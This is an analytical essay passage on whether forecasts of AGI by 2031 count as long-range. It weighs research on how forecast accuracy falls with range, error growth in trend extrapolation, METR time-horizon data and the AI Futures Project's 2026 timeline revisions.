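Most larger collections of forecasts cover much shorter periods. The best known comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers in a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions were generally about events more than a month but less than a year ahead.

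Muehlhauser reproduces the project's chart of accuracy, measured by area under the curve, at different ranges. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did little better than chance. The project's best performers, whom it called "superforecasters", were still well above chance, and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser thought this was at least compatible with their accuracy falling "fairly slowly" over longer ranges, though no one can tell whether it does from questions that lasted about a year.

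Ordinary forecasters in this tournament did no better than chance on questions one year ahead, while Tetlock's non-specialists scored 0.89 on nuclear weapons 25 years ahead. The tournament's forecasters can't have been that much worse at forecasting. The organisers had picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, which excluded easy cases such as whether Sweden would build a bomb.

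The chart also has a flaw that affects any forecast with a deadline. A commenter on Muehlhauser's article explained it with earthquakes. Suppose a region has a 50% chance of a large earthquake over the coming year, spread evenly, and nobody can predict the day. At the start of the year, the best forecast is 50%. If 11 months pass without an earthquake, the best forecast for the remaining month is about 6%. The forecaster is then much more confident and will usually score much better because most of the year has passed, despite having learned nothing about how to predict earthquakes. Forecasts of AGI by the end of 2031 will become easier in the same way, even if nobody's understanding of AI improves.

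### Comparing questions with each other, or with themselves

niplav tried to measure the effect of range on the forecasting sites Metaculus and PredictionBook, and the answer depended on what was being compared. On PredictionBook, questions that took longer to resolve received slightly *more* accurate forecasts. Metaculus at first showed a similar but much weaker pattern, which was probably noise. When niplav repeated the analysis with the site's full data, nearly 229,000 forecasts on 916 questions, it disappeared.

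Dillon (2021), in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, found the same surprising pattern on PredictionBook. Forecasts looking less than a year ahead had an average Brier score of 0.162, while those looking more than five years ahead averaged 0.140 (lower is better). The longer-range group was much smaller, with 1,369 forecasts against 36,248.

Forecasting doesn't get easier with distance, but long-range forecasts can look more accurate because people ask different questions about the distant future. Demographers can forecast the world's population in ten years better than anyone can forecast next month's share prices, and they could forecast next year's population better still. If a website has many short-range questions about markets and many long-range ones about population, its long-range forecasts will look more accurate, although accuracy falls with distance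 on both subjects. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Dillon's figures fit that explanation. He also calculated the score each group would have earned if its probabilities had been perfectly calibrated, which depends only on how close they were to 0% or 100%. That expected score improved from 0.138 for the shortest ranges to 0.118 for the longest, nearly as much as the actual score. So the long-range forecasters did better mainly because their questions allowed them to safely give more extreme probabilities. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also notes that forecasting sites concentrate on topics that competitive forecasters find interesting, so their results may not carry over to other subjects.

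To remove the effect of different questions, niplav also compared early and late forecasts on the *same* question. On both sites, later forecasts were generally more accurate, as expected. But this comparison includes the earthquake effect, and its trend can't be extrapolated over years. In the full Metaculus data, error grew so steeply with forecast length that a straight line fitted to it would reach the worst possible score at about a year.

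niplav then estimated the range at which forecasts become no better than guessing. For Metaculus the answer was 3.6 years with one plausible curve and 75 days with another. The full data gave about 21 months and 111 days. For PredictionBook the two curves gave 18 years and less than a day. With estimates this far apart, the data don't support any particular cut-off, whether at five years or at ten.

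Dillon found that forecasters on both sites overestimated how often the answer would be yes, and the bias seemed to grow as forecasts reached further ahead. Most PredictionBook questions asked whether some event would happen, and Dillon suspects that people gave too much weight to how plausible the event sounded and too little to how rarely such events happen. "AGI will exist by 2031" is a claim of this form, so people with short timelines may be making the same mistake. The bias isn't universal, though. Tetlock's forecasters slightly underestimated how many borders would change.

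### Is AI more like bombs or borders?

Where researchers directly compared forecasts five and ten years ahead, accuracy was slightly lower at ten years or no lower at all, so this research doesn't justify ruling out a forecast about AI merely because it reaches that far. It also doesn't show that AI can be forecast five years ahead, because some subjects are hard to forecast even one year ahead.

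AI resembles nuclear proliferation in that a small number of organisations are trying to build a known kind of thing, and specialists can track their progress. But by 1997 several countries had already built nuclear weapons, so forecasters knew what building them required. Nobody can list the requirements for AGI with the same confidence, and people don't agree on what would count as AGI.

AI also changes much faster than the subjects in the follow-up study. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall more quickly where the rate of change is unstable, and their rule for choosing subjects would have excluded most measures of AI progress. The slopes of 0.002 and 0.005 a year therefore probably understate how quickly accuracy falls for AI forecasts, though no one can say by how much.

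The closest thing in the study to an unprecedented event was the use of nuclear weapons in combat, which had not happened since 1945. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave it a 5% chance within ten years, and the others gave it 13%. It didn't happen, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if it had happened in those ten years, the ranking would have reversed, with the specialists getting a worse score on their 10- and 25-year forecasts combined (0.85, against 0.73 for the others). The arrival of the first AGI would likewise reverse the ranking of its forecasters, but until then each year without it will improve the scores of those who thought it unlikely, whether or not they had good reasons.

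## Is continuing a trend for a few years more reliable than telling a story about decades?

Defenders of short timelines can say that they extend a measured trend by a few years, whereas futurists told stories about the next half-century. These forecasts differ in both range and method, so if the short trend forecasts have done better, the reason might be the shorter range, the use of a trend, or both. The distinction matters because some claims of short timelines are based on a story rather than a measured trend.

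*Trend extrapolation* means fitting a measured series and continuing it. A *narrative forecast* is a sequence of events, each making the next plausible. Either kind can have a short or a long range:

- Short trend: Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on computer processors from 1970 to 2014, and used it to forecast the years to 2018. Every actual figure fell within the range they had predicted, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods.
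- Long trend: Muehlhauser reprints a forecast from 1980 that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion.
- Short story: Patrick Dixon's prediction in 1998 that cheaper phone lines would lead most households in rich countries to have several numbers by 2005.
- Long story: Ralph Peters, a US Army intelligence officer, filled his 1991 novel *The War in 2020* with future weapons. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, call some of them uncannily accurate.

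Larger samples are more informative, since it would be easy to pick four other examples that pointed the other way. Population also suits long trends unusually well, because most of the people alive in 2000 had been born by 1980.

### Forecasts graded by method and range

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes affected accuracy. Only method and range made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods, and when they covered shorter ranges. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) puts the sample at 310 forecasts and reports that a 2012 follow-up, with 1,055 forecasts, again found numerical trends and shorter ranges more accurate.

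Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened before or after the predicted date by no more than 30% of the forecast's range. Someone who predicted in 1990 that a technology would arrive in 2000 would be counted as successful if it arrived between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti, about 38–39% of forecasts reaching up to ten years succeeded by this rule, compared with 14% of longer ones.

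About three in five forecasts of one to five years failed. They did no better than forecasts of six to ten years, but the rule was stricter for the shorter forecasts. A five-year forecast had to be right to within 18 months, and a ten-year forecast to within three years. Equal success rates therefore suggest that errors, measured in years, grew roughly in proportion to the length of the forecast.

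Expert opinion produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This favours using trends to argue about short timelines, because many sceptics accept that AGI is possible and dispute only the date.

Mullins, who worked on that study, later graded 435 forecasts from 16 reports, all looking ten or more years ahead. Forecasts in this sample were not less accurate when they looked further ahead. The results by method are more useful here because they compare continuing a trend with telling a story over such long periods. The table leaves out 15 forecasts made by other methods, and its last column covers only events that eventually happened.

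| Method | Forecasts | Successful | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend | 80 | 48% | 5.4 |
| Qualitative trend | 37 | 41% | 7.3 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5.0 |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% | 6.7 |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 10.1 |

Forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded more often than scenarios. The gap would be unlikely to arise by chance if the forecasts were independent, but they weren't, because each method's results come from one to five reports. Half of the successful quantitative forecasts came from a single NASA report, *Outlook for Space*. Without it, the success rate for quantitative trends falls to about 37%, no better than the rate for models. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 study that predicted "high-IQ machines".

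The effects of subject and method are also hard to separate. Forecasts about the economy did worst, at 18%, and more than half of them used scenarios. Scenarios may have scored badly because they are a poor method or because people used them on a hard subject.

Mullins estimated that random guessing would have succeeded 21% of the time and concluded that every method beat it. But expert opinion scored below 21%. Mullins had tested only whether each method was significantly *worse* than guessing, and failing to show that a method is worse is not evidence that it is better. Muehlhauser was also not convinced by the 21% estimate.

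Kott and Perconti's results look like strong evidence against the idea that stories about decades fail. They took 81 forecasts about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including Peters's novel and a magazine article. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76, more than five times the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for forecasts of 11 years or more.

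I suspect that most of the gap comes from the grading.

Kott and Perconti counted a technology as real if, by 2020, someone in any developed country had demonstrated a working system, put one on sale or used one experimentally. Early arrival counted as success, so each technology had more than 20 years to appear. Fye and colleagues would have counted a technology that arrived ten years early as a miss. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, graded the forecasts in 2018 and did not count technologies the forecasters had failed to foresee. Their study is good evidence that informed writers can predict what will be possible in 25 years, but weak evidence that they can predict when it will become possible.

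Forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87 in their sample, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright had found a similar gap in Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, and thought the computing forecasts had succeeded because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. If that is right, some stories succeeded because they followed a trend.

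### Forecasting costs that are already known

Trend extrapolation is easier to test than storytelling, because researchers can apply it to old data. In a test called *hindcasting*, they pick a past year, set aside all later data, make a forecast and compare it with what happened.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared how well six proposed laws predicted the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, performed best. A generalised Moore's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, did almost as well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so they are not independent checks on each other.

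*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies. Each used only six years of data to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The hindcasts showed no significant bias towards optimism or pessimism at ranges up to 11 years. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied.

Their sample makes the method look somewhat better than it is. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement across their whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster doesn't know which of today's trends will look significant once later data are in.

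*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) compared trend models with expert judgement on what six energy technologies would cost in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, and the models' central estimates were closer. But both approaches underestimated progress for almost every technology. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, cautioned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covered one period and a group of related technologies. All six technologies benefited from the same climate policies, so they provide fewer than six independent tests.

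Experts can still improve a trend forecast if researchers ask them about what they know. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) had experts rate how complex a technology's components were and how much customising they needed. The researchers then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For solar and wind power, 83–100% of the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

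### How the error of a trend forecast grows

Farmer and Lafond also worked out how large the error should be. They used the logarithm of cost, because costs tend to change by percentages. In their simplest model, the logarithm changes each year by a constant amount, the *drift*, plus a random shock. The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation, σ, measures how noisy the trend is. Each year starts where the last one ended, so a shock never wears off. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift.

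Suppose a forecaster has *m* yearly changes to work with, which takes *m* + 1 annual measurements. The forecaster averages those changes to estimate the drift, then adds that average once for each of the next τ years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- New shocks arrive. Each has a variance of σ², so τ independent shocks have a total variance of τσ². Even someone who knew the drift exactly would make this error.
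- The estimated drift is wrong. An average of *m* shocks has a variance of σ²/*m*. The forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large, or τ²σ²/*m*.

Past shocks don't affect future ones in this model, so the variances add up:

variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The square root of the variance gives the typical error. With six yearly changes:

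- at 3 years, √(3 + 9/6) = √4.5, or about 2.1σ
- at 5 years, √(5 + 25/6) = √9.17, or about 3.0σ
- at 25 years, √(25 + 625/6) = √129.2, or about 11.4σ

In Farmer and Lafond's data, for example, transistor prices fell by about 39% a year, with a σ of 0.24. Over five years, that trend cuts the price to about a twelfth. The typical error, 3.0σ, is a factor of about two, so the true price could easily be a sixth or a twenty-fifth of the original. The price would then reach the forecast level about a year and a half early or late. At 25 years, the typical error is a factor of about 15, which puts the timing off by about five and a half years.

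Shorter records make every forecast worse, and long-range forecasts suffer most:

| Yearly changes in the data | 3 years ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4σ | 3.7σ | 6.6σ | 15.3σ |
| 6 | 2.1σ | 3.0σ | 5.2σ | 11.4σ |
| 20 | 1.9σ | 2.5σ | 3.9σ | 7.5σ |

When a forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, the two sources of error are equal. In longer forecasts, most of the error comes from misestimating the drift. Measuring more often within the same period doesn't reduce this error, because the average yearly change depends only on the first and last measurements. For example, the evaluation organisation METR has tracked the length of tasks that AI can complete across many models, but its data cover less than a decade.

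Farmer and Lafond found squared errors about twice as large as the formula implies, which makes the typical error about 1.4 times as large. This is probably because shocks partly carry over from one year to the next. Forecasters also have to estimate σ, and a short record can look smooth by chance. Allowing for this multiplies the expected squared error, measured against the estimated σ, by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). This factor is 1.67 for six yearly changes, 3 for four, and infinite for three. Technologies that improved faster also tended to have noisier trends, so a steep trend doesn't guarantee a precise forecast.

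The formula also holds only while the drift and the noise stay the same. If a technology reaches a physical limit or loses its funding, the error can be far larger than any figure in the table. Changes can also speed up progress. Meng and colleagues thought that new policies and market forces probably explained why energy costs fell faster than forecast. Farmer and Lafond's data included some trends that broke, but they judged that such breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. A shorter range leaves less time for a break to happen, but the formula doesn't give the chance of one.

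The choice of curve is another source of error. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the cost of making hydrogen by electrolysis, shows that several defensible models can give significantly different projections even with the same learning rate.

### Why detail makes a story less likely

A story becomes less probable with every event added to it, because all the events have to happen. Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the first two happening is 64%, and the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such steps, it is about 11%.

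People often judge a story to be more reliable than a trend. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although the second event includes the first. An invasion gives a reason for the break in relations, so adding it makes the story more convincing but less likely. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction effect.

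A forecaster can reply that a scenario only illustrates one way things could go, and that the actual forecast is a model or a set of probabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo's probabilities, for instance, stretched from 2027 to beyond 2050, while *AI 2027* described a single fast path. This reply is correct but limited. If the five-step scenario ends with AGI, then AGI has at least a 33% chance, and possibly much more, since it might arrive in other ways.

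But the reply doesn't apply to steps that the outcome depends on. If AGI could arrive only through all five steps, its probability would be 33%. A critic therefore needs to show that a doubtful step is necessary, and a defender needs to show that the forecast holds without it. A scenario's forecast usually doesn't depend on its names, dates and dialogue, but dropping the assumption that AI can speed up AI research might change the predicted date by years.

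### From a measured quantity to an event

A trend forecast of AGI also requires more than one thing to happen, though fewer things than a story about decades does. The measured quantity has to keep rising, and AGI has to follow when that quantity reaches a certain level. If the first has an 80% chance and the second has a 50% chance given the first, the chance of reaching AGI this way by the chosen date is 40%.

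The hindcasts support only the first part. Farmer and Lafond forecast what things would cost, not what people would do once those things were cheap. Dixon's phone lines show that a forecaster can predict the measured quantity correctly and still be wrong about the event. Kurzweil's 2029 date likewise depends on more than the falling price of computing, because he also had to assume how much computing it would take to match a human being.

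Forecasting over a shorter period does little to reduce this second uncertainty. Suppose some measure of AI ability is certain to double every year, but nobody knows whether AGI requires ten times today's level or a thousand times. The measure will reach the lower level in a little over three years and the higher one in about ten. Even a perfect forecast of the trend therefore leaves the date of AGI uncertain by almost seven years.

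## How far beyond its data does a five-year AI forecast reach?

A sceptic can agree that 2031 is close and still object that AI forecasts for that year reach very far. A forecast's reach can be measured in years or by how much has to change before it comes true. A 25-year forecast of world population made in 1975 had to predict growth of only about 50%, but a five-year AI forecast may assume that some measure of ability grows hundreds or thousands of times over.

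This objection is harder to answer than the one about thirty-year forecasts, because it doesn't depend on how "long-range" is defined. Testing it requires a measure of AI ability with several years of history. Forecasters have relied most on one from METR.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The *METR time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

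1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time *t* that a person needs.

The curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

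Here *a* sets how capable the agent is overall, and *b* sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent's chance of success is 50% where a − b ln t = 0, so its 50% time horizon is e^(a/b). The chance is 80% where a − b ln t = ln 4, so its 80% time horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b). For example, if *b* is 1, an agent with a 50% time horizon of eight hours has an 80% time horizon of two hours.

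A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate is an average, and an agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

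Version 1.1, released in January 2026, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic had released two months earlier, had a 50% time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. The interval is wide partly because only 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those.

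Nobody has a reliable current figure on the same scale. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In November, METR published results from much longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

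### Five years, counted in doublings

In version 1.1, the time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole record, which starts in 2019. METR rounds this to seven months. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over five years, the slowest of these rates gives about nine doublings and the fastest gives more than 20. The last column starts from Opus 4.5 and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

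| Doubling time | Doublings in five years | Growth | 5 hours 20 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8.6 | 380 times | 1 working year |
| 4 months | 15 | 33,000 times | 87 working years |
| 89 days | 20.5 | 1.5 million times | 4,000 working years |

Transistor prices fell by about 39% a year in Farmer and Lafond's data. At that rate, they would take 12 years to fall by a factor of 380 and 21 years to fall by a factor of 33,000. By that comparison, a five-year forecast of time horizons is long-range.

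But the growth factor alone makes the forecast seem to go further beyond the evidence than it does. The record from 2019 to late 2025 already covers 12 or 13 doublings, a rise of several thousand times. Doubling every seven months would add 8.6 more over five years, so the forecast is shorter than the record in both years and doublings. The two measures give similar results as long as the pace stays constant.

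A five-year forecast reaches further beyond its data when the forecaster uses the faster pace, because the evidence for that pace is more recent. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. Opus 4.5's was about 90 times as long, which is 6.5 doublings in 32 months. The forecast adds 15 more doublings, more than twice as many. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, most of the expected error then comes from misjudging the pace, which is very uncertain here. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. Over five years, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 2,600 at the slow end of that interval and about 137,000 at the fast end.

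The forecast depends heavily on METR's choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old task set and 131 days with the new one, although METR was measuring mostly the same AI models. That change alone raises the five-year growth factor from about 2,100 to about 16,000.

The multiple by which a time horizon grows is also a poor measure of how much an AI has improved. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth after GPT-4 came from passing through this 2-to-30-minute range. That can't explain the growth during 2025, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February,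 already had a time horizon of 60 minutes. Nine months later, Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes, which implies a doubling time of less than four months, though both estimates have wide intervals.

The sceptic can't settle the matter by citing a factor of 33,000, because that figure depends on a scale with no fixed relation to ability. But the defender's argument still requires the trend to continue, the measure to reach some level in time, and that level to amount to transformative AI.

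### Does the trend continue?

Over the past two years, people who expected the trend to continue have mostly erred by predicting too little progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes forecasts for 2026 that a METR researcher made when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. About a month later, the researcher thought those forecasts were much too conservative.

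Progress has also sped up on other measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. On three of them, including METR's, progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress among these models was roughly two to three times as fast as among earlier ones. The fourth measure, from a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Several accelerating curves fitted almost equally well, so Epoch AI couldn't identify a precise growth rate.

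Small differences between such curves become huge over five years. Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes four months, and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times are then 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, which add up to 4/0.1 = 40 months, so the time horizon would pass every finite length in a little over three years. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, five years contain only 9.6 doublings.

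| Each doubling takes | Growth after one year | Growth after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 7 times | 800 times |
| as long as the last | 8 times | 33,000 times |
| 10% less time than the last | 10 times | no limit, after 40 months |

After a year the three curves are hard to tell apart, because the fastest is only about one and a half times as high as the slowest, while the upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was more than four times the lower end. Epoch AI judged its curves mainly by how well they predicted the next six months, and a curve can do that well but still be badly wrong at five years. METR had found that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that shoots up to infinity, but several of the alternatives accelerate much more gradually than that curve.

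The forecasters themselves regard this as a serious problem. The AI Futures Project uses a mathematical model, the AI Futures Model, to predict when AI will automate AI research. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that people strongly disagree about how much the time horizon trend will accelerate, and that different views on this can lead to vastly different dates. The pseudonymous critic titotal has objected to how much the project's model depends on a single parameter. When a commenter changed that parameter, the predicted date moved to 2042.

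### What level would be enough?

The AI Futures Project's first major milestone is the *automated coder*, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate when this would happen. In August 2026, Lifland and his co-authors said it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite one does.

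If some finite time horizon is enough for the milestone, misjudging it by a factor of a few makes little difference to the date. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, as he estimates, that brings the date forward by only about six months. At the same rate, even a hundredfold disagreement shifts the date by only a little over two years. But if no finite time horizon is enough, the trend can continue unchanged without ever producing the milestone.

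To avoid this problem, the August update added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The authors preferred the other, which uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were:

- a present uplift of 2
- a doubling of (uplift − 1) every 5 months
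- an uplift of 20 for an automated coder

The quantity therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, it would reach 19 around May 2028.

This calculation has a clearer endpoint than one based on time horizons, but its starting point is uncertain. Surveyed Anthropic employees put their uplift at about 4, while a METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to about May 2029, and 1.04 moves it to about spring 2030.

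All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The three authors' overall forecasts still differed greatly:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

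Lifland and Halstead had the same data and worked on the same model, yet their 90% dates are 40 years apart. Part of each forecast is therefore long-range by the ten-year threshold.

### Would that level amount to transformative AI?

An automated coder would not by itself transform the economy, and a long METR time horizon doesn't guarantee even an automated coder. METR compares its tasks to work someone could hand to a new employee or freelancer who knows nothing about the project, and a computer can score the results. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that a computer can't score. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

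Two findings from November 2026 support that expectation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had added tasks that require judgement. When AI models designed new evaluations for METR, its staff judged none of them useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter because much of AI research consists of deciding what is worth trying.

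In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the time horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for real internal work with extrapolations of METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

If the gap stayed at that size, it would only cause a delay. A factor of 33 to 41 is a little over five doublings, which take less than two years at the faster pace and about three at the slower one. More damagingly, Naam found that the gap widened from June to October, as OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but if the gap keeps widening, progress on METR's tasks will become steadily less informative about ordinary work.

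Five-year forecasts reach furthest beyond their data at this third step. METR's record supports claims about well-defined software tasks, but a claim about the whole economy covers many kinds of work for which nobody has a comparable record.

### The change of speed in 2026

A METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

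The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research explained about 80% of the current acceleration.

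Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's conclusion deserves more weight than the public numbers alone would justify, because its staff saw the redacted evidence. They also reported that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

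A rival explanation for the acceleration doesn't involve AI speeding up AI research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, while Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 might be the same change arriving later. Each company would then have sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation fairly well. If it's right, there is less reason to expect the acceleration to cause further acceleration.

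OpenAI's data present a similar puzzle. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, and its *loss* measures how badly it does so. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

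The steeper line covers less than a year. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would produce a steep drop that couldn't last long. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader indexes of ability, ECI and MCI, do not show the same break. To explain this gap, METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs. So the pace of AI progress in 2026 rose sevenfold, roughly doubled or hardly changed, depending on the measure and the company.

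### A surprise within three months

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concentrate on the *superhuman AI researcher*, the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers working without AI. They used several methods:

| Method | Predicted date |
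|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing what to investigate) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | some time in 2027 |
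| The AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match the present speed-up | February 2027 |

All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The revision is based on their estimate that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. This fits METR's numbers, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7. But applying the same 80% to METR's figure for all developers gives a speed-up of only about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so an acceleration at the low end of the evidence wasn't very surprising.

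If 1.7 is right, the project's own model failed badly. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance under Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive one. A sceptic can fairly say that if trends and models can fail within three months, nobody should rely on them for five years. A defender can reply that the unexpected speed-up brought the date nearer, so it doesn't support people who think the forecasts are too early.

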